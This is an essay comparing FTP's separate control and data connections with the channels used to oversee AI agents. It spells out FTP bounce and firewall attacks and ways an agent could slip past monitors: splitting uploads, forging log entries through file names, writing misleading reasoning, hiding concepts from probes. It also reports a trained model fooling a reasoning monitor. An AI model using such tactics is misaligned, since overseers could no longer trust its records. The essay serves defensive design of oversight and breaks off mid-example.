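# FTP's separate control and data connections as a precedent for AI oversight channels

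## FTP's two connections and the signals that oversee an AI agent

The File Transfer Protocol (FTP) is a set of rules for copying files between computers on a network. It dates from 1971, when it was written for the ARPANET, the research network that preceded the internet. *File Transfer Protocol* (Postel and Reynolds, 1985), usually called RFC 959, defines the version still in force. FTP sends commands and replies over a control connection, and sends files and directory listings over a separate data connection, which programs usually open anew for each transfer.

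An AI agent is a model that acts through tools such as a shell or a browser. The people responsible for an agent need to see what it does, approve or refuse some of its actions, and stop it when something goes wrong. Their messages can share a channel with the agent's ordinary work (in-band) or use a separate one (out-of-band). FTP's control connection is an early out-of-band channel with about fifty years of documented use, including the period when firewalls had to handle it.

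### One FTP session

Suppose a client, a program on a user's computer, needs to fetch a file from a server. The user's computer has the address 10.0.0.5. A connection on the internet runs between two endpoints. Each endpoint consists of an address, which identifies the computer, and a port, a number that determines which program on that computer receives the traffic.

An FTP server listens on port 21, and the client's connection to that port becomes the control connection. The server sends the greeting `220 Service ready`. Every reply consists of a three-digit code for the client program followed by text for a human reader. The client sends `USER Doe`, receives code 331 (password needed), sends `PASS mumble`, and receives code 230 (user logged in).

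Next the two sides have to settle where the data connection will go. The client picks an unused port, say 50000, starts to listen there, and sends this line over the control connection:

`PORT 10,0,0,5,195,80`

The first four numbers are the address, 10.0.0.5, and the last two are the port. A port number occupies 16 bits, and FTP writes it as two 8-bit halves, so the port is 195 × 256 + 80 = 50000. This ordinary command violates the standard's formal grammar, which allows only integers from 1 to 255 in these positions and so excludes the two zeros. Bernstein, in *The PASV, RETR, REST, and PORT verbs*, a guide for FTP implementers, calls the grammar wrong on this point.

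The server answers with code 200 but does not connect yet. When the client requests a file with `RETR test.pl1`, the server sends code 150, which announces the data connection, and then connects from its own port 20 to port 50000 at 10.0.0.5. If the attempt fails, the client receives code 425. Otherwise the server sends the file over the new connection, then closes that connection to mark the end of the file. The server then sends `226 Closing data connection` over the control connection, which is still open. Bernstein warns that this reply does not guarantee that the client has the whole file, so the client has to check the data connection for errors.

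To transfer a second file, the client normally uses a new port and sends a new PORT command, because TCP, the protocol underneath both connections, imposes a waiting period before the same pair of endpoints can be reused. Postel and Reynolds describe transfer modes that avoid this wait by marking the end of a file inside the data and leaving the connection open. Bellovin (1994) reported in *Firewall-Friendly FTP* that most client programs instead chose a new port every time and announced it with PORT. The control connection therefore carried a new network address, as text, for nearly every file.

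The PASV command lets the client, rather than the server, open the data connection. The client sends `PASV` with no arguments, and the server picks a port, listens on it and replies with something like `227 Entering Passive Mode (192,0,2,7,200,10)`, which means port 200 × 256 + 10 = 51210 at address 192.0.2.7. The client then connects to that port. RFC 959 specified the format of this reply loosely, and servers put different text around the numbers, so Bernstein advises programmers to find the first digit, skip past the fourth comma and read only the port, ignoring the address.

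With either command, one party sends the address to which the other connects. That address need not be the sender's own. Postel and Reynolds describe a transfer between two servers, A and B, directed by a client on a third machine. The client sends PASV to A, copies the address from A's reply into a PORT command for B, and then tells one server to send a file and the other to store it. B connects to A, and the file never passes through the client's machine.

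### Why the designers used two connections

In the first FTP proposal, *A File Transfer Protocol* (1971), Abhay Bhushan of MIT recommended a single connection for both data and control information. He had considered using two, and conceded in an endnote that a separate control link "would simplify aborts, error recoveries and synchronization". But he preferred to handle an abort by closing the connection and reopening it with an abort message. A revision of June 1971, *The File Transfer Protocol*, kept the single connection.

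By the following spring Bhushan was more open to a split, mainly for efficiency. Each ARPANET connection had a byte size, and 8 bits suited typed commands but not files on a machine such as the PDP-10, which worked best with 36-bit units. Bhushan (1972), in *Another Look At Data And File Transfer Protocols*, pointed to CPYNET, a system by Ray Tomlinson and others that sent its commands over one connection, closed it, and opened another with a better byte size for the file. But the paper also reports that the builders of the Datacomputer, a large shared data store, saw an advantage in mixing data and control.

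Participants in a workshop at MIT on April 15, 1972 decided to use separate connections for data and control information. This is the first decision in the minutes, Bhushan's *Data and File Transfer Workshop Notes* (1972), which give no reason for it. The specification published that July, Bhushan's *The File Transfer Protocol* (1972), is based on that decision.

The reasons for using two connections are known mostly from recollections decades later. John Day, who helped finish the 1973 version of the protocol, gave three in order of importance in *Why FTP uses two ports?* (2012). The main one was to keep commands from getting stuck behind the data. Networks were slow and much of a file could be waiting in buffers, so a user who wanted to abort a transfer needed the command to take effect before the buffers drained. Day had said the same ten years earlier, in a message that Reed (2002) quotes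 in *FTP design*, where he wrote that a cancel command must not be "stuck behind half a file". In another message that year, Day (2002), in *FTP design*, mentioned a milder need. Computers of the time would switch to other tasks in the middle of a transfer, and users wanted to check whether the far end was still working on theirs.

Day's second reason was the transfer between two other machines. The third was the TIP, a small device that connected terminals to the ARPANET and had too little memory to run an FTP program. The person at the terminal did the client's work, typing four-letter commands and reading the replies, while the file went to a printer attached to the TIP. Day also attributes the server's role in opening the data connection to these limits. A user could not be sure when a slow server would be ready to accept a connection, and a further message to announce it would have put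 more work on the user's side.

David Reed discussed the design with Bhushan at the time, but describes himself as a spectator and remembers it from a programmer's point of view. According to Reed (2001), in *FTP data port*, two connections removed the need to interleave commands and data in one stream and then find the boundaries again after an error. Reed also recalls that the design was meant to let a client set up transfers between other machines.

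These are memories of events thirty or forty years old, but evidence from the period supports Day's main reason. In a 1971 endnote, Bhushan listed aborts first among the benefits of a separate link. The byte-size argument, prominent in writing from April 1972, barely appears in what people remember.

Security is not among the reasons given for the split, though the word occurs in the early documents in a narrower sense. Once data has its own connection, somebody has to check that the right party is at the other end. Bhushan's specification of July 1972 had the server announce its socket (the ARPANET's counterpart of a port) so that the user could check it. In *FTP Server-Server Interaction*, Thomas and Clements (1973) proposed that a user could restrict a listening server to connections from one named host and socket. Bressler and Thomas (1973) kept the restriction as an option in *FTP Server-Server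 Interaction-II*, the proposal that introduced PASV. All three measures addressed a problem that the split had created. The closest anyone came to suggesting a security motive was in a further message in *FTP data port* (2001), where Reed guessed that "security" (the quotation marks are Reed's) explained why the server opened the data connection. Bob Braden, who worked on the specification in 1973 and 1974, replied there that Day's account of the TIPs was the correct explanation. Nobody in this record describes the second connection as a defence against hostile data, which affects how good a precedent FTP is.

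FTP's use of two connections did not by itself require addresses in commands. According to Day's contribution to *FTP data port* (2001), the preferred way to locate the data connection was a fixed offset from the number of the control connection, with no address in any message. The PORT command descends from one called SOCK, which existed so that a user at a TIP could direct a file to the printer's port. Day calls it "One more kludge that has taken on a life of its own" and thinks the designers should have deleted it when the TIPs disappeared.

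A separate connection also did not ensure that a cancel command would work. FTP's command for this is `ABOR`, and a server that acts on it closes the data connection and confirms the abort over the control connection. But some servers could not watch both connections at once, so the command could reach the server and go unread. For those servers, Postel and Reynolds recommend that the client send two special signals to get the server's attention before sending the command.

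A few years later, the designers of TCP also considered separating control from data, but they put both in one stream. Day's *Why FTP uses two ports?* (2012) quotes a message in which Jack Haverty, who was writing the first TCP for Unix at the time, recalls the debate of about 1978. Out-of-band control was more powerful, but it took more code and caused awkward synchronization problems, which several of the participants knew from working on FTP. Haverty is still not sure that using one stream was a good idea.

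### Firewalls and address translators

In 1972, FTP's designers did not have to plan for devices between client and server that would inspect or alter the traffic, but two kinds later became common.

*Guidelines on Firewalls and Firewall Policy* (Scarfone and Hoffman, 2009) defines a firewall as a device or program that controls traffic between networks or hosts with different security postures. It typically sits between an organization's own computers and the internet. The simplest kind, the packet filter, applies a list of rules to each packet (the unit in which networks carry data) without analyzing its content (NIST, 2009). More advanced firewalls also keep track of open connections and block packets that do not fit them. FTP with PORT is hard for a packet filter to handle because the data connection comes from outside and goes to a port that the client chose a moment earlier. Bellovin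 describes a common compromise, blocking incoming connections only to ports below 1024, but considers it risky because dangerous services also listen on higher ports. Bellovin recommended that clients use PASV instead, so that both connections start from inside. This shifts the difficulty to the firewall in front of the server, but there are far fewer servers than clients, and administrators can secure them one by one.

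An address translator, or NAT, lets many computers share one public address. Computers in a home or office often have private addresses such as 10.0.0.5, which the public internet cannot deliver to. *Traditional NAT* (Srisuresh and Egevang, 2001) describes a translator that maps many private addresses and their ports to a single public address and its ports. The translator rewrites the addresses in each packet's header, which the network uses for delivery, and reverses the change for packets that come back. But a PORT command carries its address in the packet's content, where the translator leaves `10,0,0,5` unchanged. The server therefore receives a valid command to connect to an address it cannot reach. *Protocol Complications with NAT* (Holdrege and Srisuresh, 2001) lists FTP among the applications that translators usually break. It adds that a translator treats the data and control connections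 as unrelated because it has no information linking them.

Manufacturers dealt with both difficulties by adding an application-level gateway, a component that reads and acts on a particular protocol's messages. An FTP gateway searches the control connection for PORT commands and 227 replies, rewrites the address if necessary, and allows the announced data connection through. Srisuresh and Egevang call the FTP gateway the most popular one on address translators. The device running the gateway belonged to neither the client nor the server but acted on text that one of them had written, and attackers learned to craft that text for their own purposes.

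### Agents, harnesses and monitors

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when ordinary software around it, called the harness, acts on that text. The harness assembles the model's input from the operator's instructions, the user's task and whatever has happened so far. The model's output may contain a tool call, which is a request in an agreed format for an action such as running a shell command or opening a web page. The harness finds the call in the text, executes it, adds the result to the input and runs the model again. This continues until the model answers without making another call or the harness reaches a limit on time or cost.

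A tool call resembles a PORT command only in its first step, when one party writes a line and another party's software acts on it. A shell command can then start other programs, which may write files and open network connections without producing another line for the harness to read.

A monitor is a program, model or person that examines what an agent does and can block it or raise an alarm. It may be a short list of rules, such as one that blocks any command to delete files outside a given directory, or a second language model that reads the agent's tool calls and their results, sometimes with the reasoning the agent wrote before acting, and scores how suspicious they look. People often read only the cases with the highest scores. Some monitors check each action before it runs, while the harness waits, and others work afterwards from stored records. A packet filter may need only an address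 and a port to decide whether a connection can pass, but a monitor usually has to read far more, because the danger of a shell command lies in its text, which the agent wrote.

The messages that people and monitors use to supervise an agent are its oversight signals. They come in four kinds:

| Oversight signal | What it contains | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Record | An action of the agent, its result, the time | From the harness or the operating system to a log, and from the log to monitors |
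| Verdict | A monitor's judgement, such as "allow", "block" or a score | From the monitor to the harness, or to a person who investigates |
| Approval | Permission for a particular action | From a person to the harness, in answer to a request |
| Stop order | An order to halt one action or the whole agent | From a person or monitor to the harness, or to the machine on which the agent runs |

Suppose a company sets an agent to free up disk space on a server, and the agent issues a command to delete a directory of old backups. The harness logs the command, and a monitor reads the log and flags the command for human review. An administrator reads the command and the agent's explanation of it, then approves. A minute later, the administrator realizes that the directory also holds this month's backups and sends a stop order. If the order goes to the harness, the harness can kill the deletion at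 once. If the administrator types it into the conversation with the agent, it becomes part of the model's next input, which a simple harness doesn't send until the deletion has finished, so the order waits in a queue like Day's cancel command.

The agent's own writing also affects the other signals. The log contains the agent's command word for word, the verdict is based on the log, and the administrator gave approval partly because of the agent's explanation. FTP used separate connections, and failures followed when other devices acted on the text inside one of them. Does this history support a rule that the signals used to oversee an agent should travel on a channel the agent cannot write to? And what would "cannot write to" have to mean when much of what an overseer reads is the agent's own words?

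## What it means that a system cannot write to a channel

FTP's control connection was separate from the one that carried files, but the client wrote to it throughout the session. A separate connection therefore doesn't stop a system from writing to a channel. That requires restricting who can send on it, and computer security has had a precise account of such restrictions since the early 1990s.

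### Channels and their possible senders

*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) counts many things as channels, including a wire from a terminal, a network connection, a program's call to the operating system, and even a message that decrypts correctly with a particular key. A computer receives statements only through such channels. A person's message reaches a program through keystrokes, wires and ports, so the computer has to infer from the channel who is responsible for it. A channel has integrity, in the paper's sense, if the receiver knows who can send on it. The senders don't have to be honest, so a connection on which only a known liar can send still has integrity because the receiver knows who the sender is.

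For an oversight signal, "the agent cannot write to the channel" means that the overseer knows who can send on it and the agent is not among them. Indirect access counts as being able to send. If the harness keeps its log in a file, and the agent's shell runs under an account that can change that file, the agent is a possible sender even if it has never written to the log.

Labeling each message with its sender's name does not stop a system from writing to another sender's channel. If the harness and the agent both add lines to the same file, and each line begins with its author's name, the file carries two subchannels. But anything that can write to the file can put any name on a line. As Lampson and colleagues point out, the subchannels are therefore no more trustworthy than the channel that carries them.

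The theory also has a notation for quotation, in which "A | B says s" (read "A quoting B says s") means that A says that B says s. B may never have said s, because A could be mistaken or lying. Suppose the agent writes "Dana approved this" and the harness copies the sentence into the log. The log then holds the harness quoting the agent quoting Dana. A reader who trusts the harness can conclude that the agent wrote the sentence, but would also have to trust the agent to conclude that Dana approved anything.

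### Biba's rule

Knowing the senders does not settle which of them should have access. Ken Biba proposed a rule for this in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a study for the US Air Force connected with a secure version of the Multics operating system. Biba gave an integrity level to every subject (an active program) and every object (a store of information, such as a file). An object's level reflects the damage that unauthorized changes to it could do. A subject's level depends largely on how far the organization trusts its user. The strict form of the policy has two main rules, which Young, in *Modeling Integrity*, a university lecture, writes as follows, with i for the integrity level:

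- Reading: subject s can read object o only if i(s) ≤ i(o).
- Writing: subject s can write to object o only if i(o) ≤ i(s).

Suppose the agent has level 1, and the monitor and its log have level 2. The writing rule stops the agent from writing to the log, since 2 ≤ 1 is false. The reading rule exists because a trusted program that reads bad data may do the damage itself. MITRE's report compares a direct threat to a knife attack and an indirect one to poison hidden in food. With both rules in force, information never moves from one object to another at a higher level, because each program along the path has read only from its own level or above and written only to its own level or below.

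A monitor, however, has to read what the agent produced. For a level 2 monitor and a level 1 transcript, the reading rule again requires 2 ≤ 1, so strict integrity would ban monitoring along with tampering. The report also describes two looser policies. Under the low-water mark policy, a program may read anything but drops to the level of the least trusted thing it has read. A monitor would drop to level 1 on opening the transcript and could no longer write its verdict into a level 2 object. Under the ring policy, levels stay fixed and programs may read at any level, while the writing rule still applies. Each program must then check for itself whatever it reads from lower levels.

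AI monitors work under something like the ring policy. Yet according to Young, only the strict version had much lasting influence, and people usually mean that version by "the Biba model". A designer who cites that model to keep an agent out of its overseer's records is relying on its rule against writing to higher-integrity data, but the overseer has to break its other rule, against reading lower-integrity data. *SPA* (2026), a paper on controlling information flow in AI agents, avoids this conflict by wording Biba's principle to say that low-integrity data should not influence actions that require higher-integrity inputs. On that wording, a monitor may read the agent's text, and the designer has to decide which of the monitor's decisions may depend on it.

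### Forging, tampering and shaping

An agent could "write to" its record in three senses. It forges when it adds a message that appears to come from someone else, such as a line in the harness's format or an "allow" verdict. It tampers when it changes or deletes others' messages. It shapes the record when an observer that is working correctly records something different because of what the agent did or wrote. For example, an FTP client that sends a PORT command shapes a firewall's list of permitted connections without access to the list.

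Permissions and separate machines can in principle prevent forging and tampering, though keeping a stored log intact is a considerable problem. They cannot prevent shaping. MITRE's report says that a subject modifies information if it changes the value so that someone who observes it ends up in a different state than before. Taken literally, that includes an agent whose ordinary actions fill a log, so an absolute ban on writing would have to stop the log from responding to the agent at all.

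Such a log would be useless, and a little information theory makes this exact. Let A be the agent's action and S the signal that reaches the monitor. Their mutual information, in bits, is

I(A;S) = Σ p(a,s) log₂ [ p(a,s) / (p(a) p(s)) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of actions and signals. It is zero exactly when A and S are independent, which means that p(a,s) = p(a) p(s) for every pair. Dividing by p(s) gives p(a|s) = p(a). The probability of each action is the same after the monitor has seen the signal as it was before.

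If one action in a hundred is harmful, a signal independent of the agent's actions leaves the chance of harm at 1%, whatever it shows. Suppose a second signal flags 90% of harmful actions and 5% of harmless ones. Out of 10,000 actions, it flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so a flagged action is harmful with probability 90/585, or about 15%. This signal carries about 0.03 of the 0.08 bits per action needed to remove all doubt, and it can do so only because the agent's choice changes what the monitor receives.

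*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) proves a related bound for monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Let X be the prompt, Z the reasoning, and Y the property the monitor looks for, such as cheating on a test. An ideal monitor can gain at most √(2 I(Y;Z|X)) in accuracy from reading Z as well as X, so it gains nothing if Z adds no information about Y beyond what X provides. Information in the reasoning doesn't guarantee a gain, because it may be about the model's answer rather than the property, and a real monitor may miss relevant information.

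Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves a similar limit without probabilities. If two histories leave identical records but a claim about the agent is true in only one of them, no sound rule that reads only those records can confirm or reject the claim. When the agent cannot influence a log at all, every pair of histories leaves identical records in it.

A workable requirement is therefore that the agent affects the record only through what it does, as the observer measures it, and not through what it says. Formally, p(s|a,m) = p(s|a), where s is the recorded signal, a is the action and m is the agent's account of that action. Once the action is fixed, rewording the account does not change the probability distribution of the signal.

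The agent can still influence the record through its actions. If an observer flags uploads larger than one gigabyte, the agent can split a large upload into small ones, and the record will be accurate but raise no alarm. To do this, though, the agent has to change its behavior, which may take time or defeat its purpose, whereas writing a reassuring sentence takes almost no effort. How much the agent can hide also depends on what the observer measures. An observer that only counts bytes cannot distinguish a holiday video from a customer database of the same size.

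### Observed and reported values

A value in a record is observed if the observer measured it, and reported if the observer copied it from what the supervised party wrote. The Linux firewall similarly keeps one list of connections it has detected and another of connections that an FTP command has only announced. Both kinds of value can be wrong, since clocks and sensors fail, but an agent can falsify a reported value just by writing something else.

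Suppose an agent pushes code, which means that it copies the code from the machine it works on to a repository on a hosting service. The company lets agents push to private repositories but requires a person's approval for public ones. The record of one push has five fields:

| Field | Entry | Who supplies the value | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:02:07 | The harness, from its own clock | Observed |
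| Command run | `git push mirror main # internal backup` | The harness, which copies the text it sent to the shell; the agent composed that text | Observed as the text that ran; reported as a description of anything else |
| Destination public? | Yes | A separate program that asks the hosting service | Observed |
| Stated reason | "Backing up to our internal mirror" | The agent | Reported |
| Claimed approval | "Dana approved this at 13:50" | The agent, quoting Dana | Reported |

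Whether a field is observed or reported depends on how the harness gets its value, not on the field's name. The time is an observed value here, but it would be a reported one if the harness copied the date stored with the code, because git, the program that manages the code, lets whoever saves a version set that date. The destination would be a reported value if the harness asked the agent whether it was public, or guessed from the nickname `mirror`, which git looks up in a settings file that the agent can usually edit. To observe it, a program outside the agent's control has to find the address that the push actually contacted and check with the hosting service whether strangers can read that repository. The result holds only for that moment, because someone could make a private repository public an hour later.

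A reported value can cause harm even if the agent isn't lying. The agent could believe that `mirror` is internal, and a rule that relied on its report would let the push through. If the rule uses the observed destination instead, the company can enforce its policy without reading the stated reason.

The company also needs an observed value in place of the claimed approval. It can get one from the system where Dana records approvals, though even a genuine approval does not show what the approver understood. Zhao describes a hypothetical case in which a firm requires a person to approve every outside email with an attachment, and each approval covers only that recipient and file. An authorization server records the approvals, and a mail gateway records each delivery with a hash of the attachment (a fingerprint calculated from its content). For one email, the server holds an approval for the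 right recipient and hash, and the gateway logs a matching delivery four seconds later. For another, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat interface, but the server's complete log has no approval. Zhao counts the second email as a violation but allows that the user may have meant to send it.

Some software already marks where its values come from. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) describes a research assistant that records which step produced each file. It labels the link "observed", or "inferred" if a neighbouring step could have absorbed the change. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, distinguishes how a record was produced from how well it is protected against changes. The two need to be separate because a log can preserve a false statement without alteration.

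Readers do badly when they have to work out afterwards where each value came from. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) had three language models read records of agents' runs, answer questions about them and quote the passages they relied on. A mechanical rule then labelled each passage by its author: the agent itself, the harness filing a tool's output, or someone outside the harness. By this rule, 69%, 41% and 48% of the three models' quotations were not the agent's own words. When the models labelled the passages themselves, those shares were 18, 55 and 46 percentage points higher. The program that writes a record should therefore label each value's source as it writes, while it still has that information.

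An overseer that relies on a single source may be unable to correct for distortion in it, however clever the overseer is. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies this problem for an agent that learns from rewards, which is in the overseer's position because it depends on a signal that may be false. In the paper's example, a house robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and shows the maximum. The paper measures a strategy by its regret, the true reward it loses compared with the best strategy for the actual environment. If any corruption is possible, every strategy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst strategy, because for every world in which the shower reading is false, there is another with the same readings in which it is true and the reading for, say, baking cakes is false. Limiting the number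 of corrupt states is not enough to rescue standard learners, because they learn about each state only while they are in it. Feedback from elsewhere helps, as when the robot asks someone in the kitchen about the shower. The hosting service in the code example provides this kind of outside feedback. If at most q states are corrupt, a learner can find the true reward of every state, provided that it can observe each one either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states, so that the majority of observations must be correct. This theorem assumes the limit q, which an agent that could mislead many observers at once might exceed.

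### Cases where words and actions overlap

The shell ignores everything after the `#` in the command above, so the comment `# internal backup` has no effect on the push. The harness should still record the comment, since the agent did send it. But a monitor that lowers the command's suspicion score because of the comment violates the requirement, since the action would have been the same without it. Removing comments before the monitor reads the command prevents only the simplest version of this problem. The agent could still put the same words in an `echo` command, which prints text on the screen, or in an unused variable. It is safer to keep the full text for investigators and base automatic decisions on effects, such as which program started and which address it contacted.

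A file name is harder to disregard. If the agent calls a file `approved_release.zip`, the operating system needs that name to find the file, so choosing it is part of the action. An observer can use the name to identify the file and get its description from elsewhere, for instance by hashing the content, as Zhao's gateway does. If the logging program is careless, the agent can also forge a log entry just by choosing a file name. Unix systems allow line breaks in names, so when the program copies a name into the log, the second half may look like a new entry from the harness. Lampson and colleagues allow any encoding of a statement "as long as it can be parsed unambiguously", and a log meets that condition only if it marks the start and end of quoted text in a way that the text cannot imitate.

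The reasoning a model writes before it acts is a reported value when a monitor treats it as an explanation, but it can be better evidence than a reason given afterwards because the model's later output may depend on it. A model that needs to work through a plan in writing may have to reveal the plan. Training can weaken this dependence. Anwar and colleagues trained a model on difficult mathematics problems in which any negative answer earned the same reward as a correct one. A second model checked the reasoning for signs of this trick, and its judgement counted towards the reward. The trained model learned to write reasoning that looked genuine while still exploiting the trick. Adding a reward for mutual information between the reasoning and the answer reduced the problem. The researchers also found that reasoning can become misleading without any training pressure on it, so avoiding that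 pressure is not enough to make it reliable.

A model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, come closest to a signal that the agent does not write. The overseer reads them with its own instrument, often a small classifier called a probe, but the agent may still have some influence over them. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models told not to think about a concept could largely hide it from probes. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) found that a minority of models could shift the readings even when the text stayed the same. A rule that separates what an agent does from what it says does not cover this case, because some models can change a probe's reading, which is an observed value, without taking any outward action or writing a different word.

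## FTP servers and firewalls that acted on what a client wrote

In a PORT command, the client reports an address and port, and the address need not be its own. During the 1990s people found several ways to exploit this. CERT/CC (1998), the group at Carnegie Mellon University that publishes warnings about security flaws, traced them all to the fact that the command's contents are "not trustworthy as they are under the control of a potential attacker". FTP servers relied on those contents to open data connections, and firewalls relied on them to decide which connections to admit.

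### The bounce attack

In a bounce attack, the client gives the FTP server the address of a third machine, and the server connects to it. *FTP Security Considerations* (Allman and Ostermann, 1999) explains how an attacker could forge email this way. Mail servers, like FTP servers, accept commands as lines of text. The attacker uploads a file containing the commands for sending a message, then sends a PORT command with the mail server's address and port. When the attacker requests the file with `RETR`, the FTP server connects to the mail server and sends it the file, and the mail server carries out each line. The victim has trouble finding out who sent the message because the attacker never connects to the mail server.

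The attack, which Bernstein's *PASV security and PORT security* calls "connection laundering", also gives the attacker the FTP server's access to other machines on the network. CERT/CC describes a site with a public FTP server and an internal web server behind its firewall. Outsiders cannot reach the web server, which uses port 8080, but the firewall does not block a connection from the FTP server because it starts inside. Other services of the period, including rlogin (remote login) and NFS (file sharing), decided whom to admit by network address. RFC 959 specifies that the server connects from port 20, and *The FTP Bounce Attack* (Hobbit, 1995) reports that some sites let connections from that port through their firewalls so that their users could receive files.

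A programmer known as Hobbit, who distributed security fixes for the popular server wu-ftpd, described a more elaborate case. At the time, the United States restricted exports of cryptographic software, so an American FTP server might refuse to send it to foreign addresses. A user in France gets around the refusal through an American university's FTP server, which lets anyone upload files. The user writes a file of FTP commands that log in, direct the data to a port in France and fetch the source code. The user then uploads the file and tells the university's server to send it to port 21 of the restricted server. The restricted server receives a login from an American address, executes the commands and sends the code to France. Most servers stopped work if the control connection closed early, so Hobbit padded the file with about 60 kilobytes of null characters to keep the connection open.

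The university's server opened a data connection to port 21 on the restricted server and sent a file over it. Because the connection arrived at port 21, the restricted server treated it as a control connection and ran the commands in the file. Each server kept commands and files apart, but the attacker could turn a file into commands by choosing the port to which the first server sent it.

Allman and Ostermann suggest that servers refuse any PORT command that names a port below 1024, the range reserved for well-known services, and reply with code 504. Services on higher ports, such as the internal web server on port 8080, remain exposed. Administrators can also disable PORT altogether or stop users from downloading files they have uploaded, although with the second option an attacker can still disrupt some services by sending them random data. Before sending files that must not leave an organization,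 the server should check the addresses of the remote computers on both connections, using the addresses it has observed instead of the one the client wrote.

A CERT/CC advisory first issued in 1997 offered no clear-cut solution, because the FTP standard required the behavior that made the attack possible. Manufacturers responded in different ways. Microsoft's server refused a PORT command if its address differed from the source address of the control connection. It also refused ports below 1024 other than 20, unless an administrator changed a setting named `EnablePortAttack`. Sun's server refused low ports but still connected to any machine. The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system, kept PORT as it was and changed every vulnerable service to reject connections from port 20.

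Microsoft's comparison makes the address in the command redundant, since the server refuses any address that differs from the one it has already observed. Hobbit had recommended the same check in 1995 but pointed out that, although it prevents a server from acting as the relay, it does not protect the restricted server in the example. The user could have the code delivered to the university's machine, where the control connection came from, and collect it there.

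Restricting PORT to the client's own address also ended transfers between two servers, for which PASV had been invented. A server that receives a PORT command with a third machine's address cannot distinguish a legitimate transfer from a bounce attack, since both use the same commands. Bernstein recounts how the feature disappeared. A 1989 internet standard had required every server to support PASV so that these transfers would work. In early 1995, security-conscious programmers began to restrict PORT. Hobbit, one of them, admitted with mock sympathy that this broke third-party transfers. The developers of wu-ftpd disabled the feature in 1997, and by 1999 most sites could no longer rely on it. CERT/CC had received no first-hand reports of applications that stopped working as a result. PASV survived because Bellovin had promoted it as a way to get through firewalls.

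### Address translators that rewrite the command

A server can ignore the address in a PORT command, but a translator has to act on it, or the transfer fails. Suppose the computer at 10.0.0.5 shares the public address 203.0.113.7, and the translator reserves public port 61000 for the coming data connection. Since 61000 = 238 × 256 + 72, the translator changes the line

`PORT 10,0,0,5,195,80`

into

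`PORT 203,0,113,7,238,72`

and notes that connections to port 61000 should go to port 50000 at 10.0.0.5.

The replacement line is three characters longer, so the client and server no longer agree on TCP sequence numbers. TCP numbers every byte in a connection so that the receiver can put packets in order and discard repeats. The client sent 22 bytes, including the two characters that end the line. If the first byte was number 1000, the client numbers its next command from 1022, but the server has received 25 bytes and expects number 1025. When the client sends `RETR test.pl1`, the server treats the first three bytes as repeats and drops them, which leaves the meaningless command `R test.pl1`.

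To prevent this, the translator adds 3 to the sequence number of every later packet from the client and subtracts 3 from the numbers in the server's acknowledgements. Srisuresh and Egevang specify a table that records each control connection's endpoint addresses and ports, the current difference in sequence numbers, and a timestamp. Every further PORT command or PASV reply can change the difference, so a second transfer with numbers of the same length would raise it to 6. If the client encrypts the control connection, the translator cannot do any of this because it can no longer find the command.

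When a client behind a translator sends a PORT command to the server, the command also changes a table on the translator, although nothing in its text specifies that change. The translator also has to guess which connections carry FTP, usually from the port number. In a discussion on Bugtraq, a mailing list about security flaws, der Mouse (2000) objected to translators that rewrite data on the blind assumption that anything sent to port 21 is FTP. Der Mouse called this "piling brokenness on top of brokenness" and said nobody should be surprised if it collapsed.

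### Java applets that spoke FTP

Firewalls with an FTP gateway also acted on PORT commands, by letting in the data connections that the commands specified. The client was inside the protected network, so its requests seemed safe to grant.

A Java applet was a small program that a web page delivered and the visitor's browser ran. To keep applets harmless, browsers let them connect only to the server they had come from. CERT/CC describes an attack that works within this restriction. When someone behind a firewall visits the attacker's page, the applet connects to port 21 on the attacker's server, which the browser permits, and behaves like an FTP client. It then sends a PORT command with the address of a protected computer and the port for telnet, a remote login service. The firewall detects a PORT command from inside and lets the attacker's server connect to the login service, a connection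 it would otherwise have blocked.

David Martin, Sivaramakrishnan Rajagopalan and Avi Rubin published this attack in 1996. Martin wrote in an announcement, forwarded in *Paper on Java risks to firewalls* (Riddle, 1996), that the weakness came from the combination of Java and the firewall, not from either alone. Java's designers assumed that a connection back to the applet's own server could do no harm. That was true until there was a firewall on the path that changed its rules according to what the connection carried.

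Other applets could exploit a firewall without FTP. *Blocking Java Applets at the Firewall*, a 1997 talk by Martin, Rajagopalan and Rubin, describes a web page that names the firewall's own proxy (a program that forwards connections for the computers inside) as the place to fetch the applet. The proxy fetches it from the attacker's site. The browser treats the applet as coming from the proxy and lets it connect there, and the proxy forwards its traffic anywhere. Martin, Rajagopalan and Rubin concluded that insiders could no longer be trusted just because they were inside the firewall.

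*The Java applet sandbox and stateful firewalls* (Weimer, 2005) showed that the FTP version still worked nine years later against the two firewalls tested, both on Linux. Weimer considered the risk fairly low, because the attacker still needs a vulnerable service behind the opened port. But better parsing would not remove the risk, because an applet can follow the FTP standard perfectly, and the firewall then cannot distinguish its PORT command from one sent by the user's own FTP program. The firewall could correctly identify the computer that sent the command, but the channel's possible senders, in the sense of Lampson and colleagues, included everyone whose web pages that computer loaded.

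### FireWall-1 in February 2000

With PASV, the server writes the address and port in its 227 reply. *FireWall-1 FTP Server Vulnerability* (McDonald and Lopatic, 2000) showed how a client could compose such a reply, even though an organization that puts a firewall in front of its own FTP server might expect to rely on that server's replies.

Check Point's commercial firewall, FireWall-1, inspected each packet that the server sent on the control connection. If a packet began with "227 " (including the space), the firewall read the address and port that followed. If that address matched the packet's source address, the firewall allowed a connection from outside to that port.

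A client cannot send packets from the server's address, but many FTP servers repeat an unrecognized command in their error message. If a client sends `227 (172,16,0,2,128,7)` as a command, the server replies with error code 500, a quotation mark, and then the client's text. The packet carrying that reply begins with "500", so the firewall ignores it.

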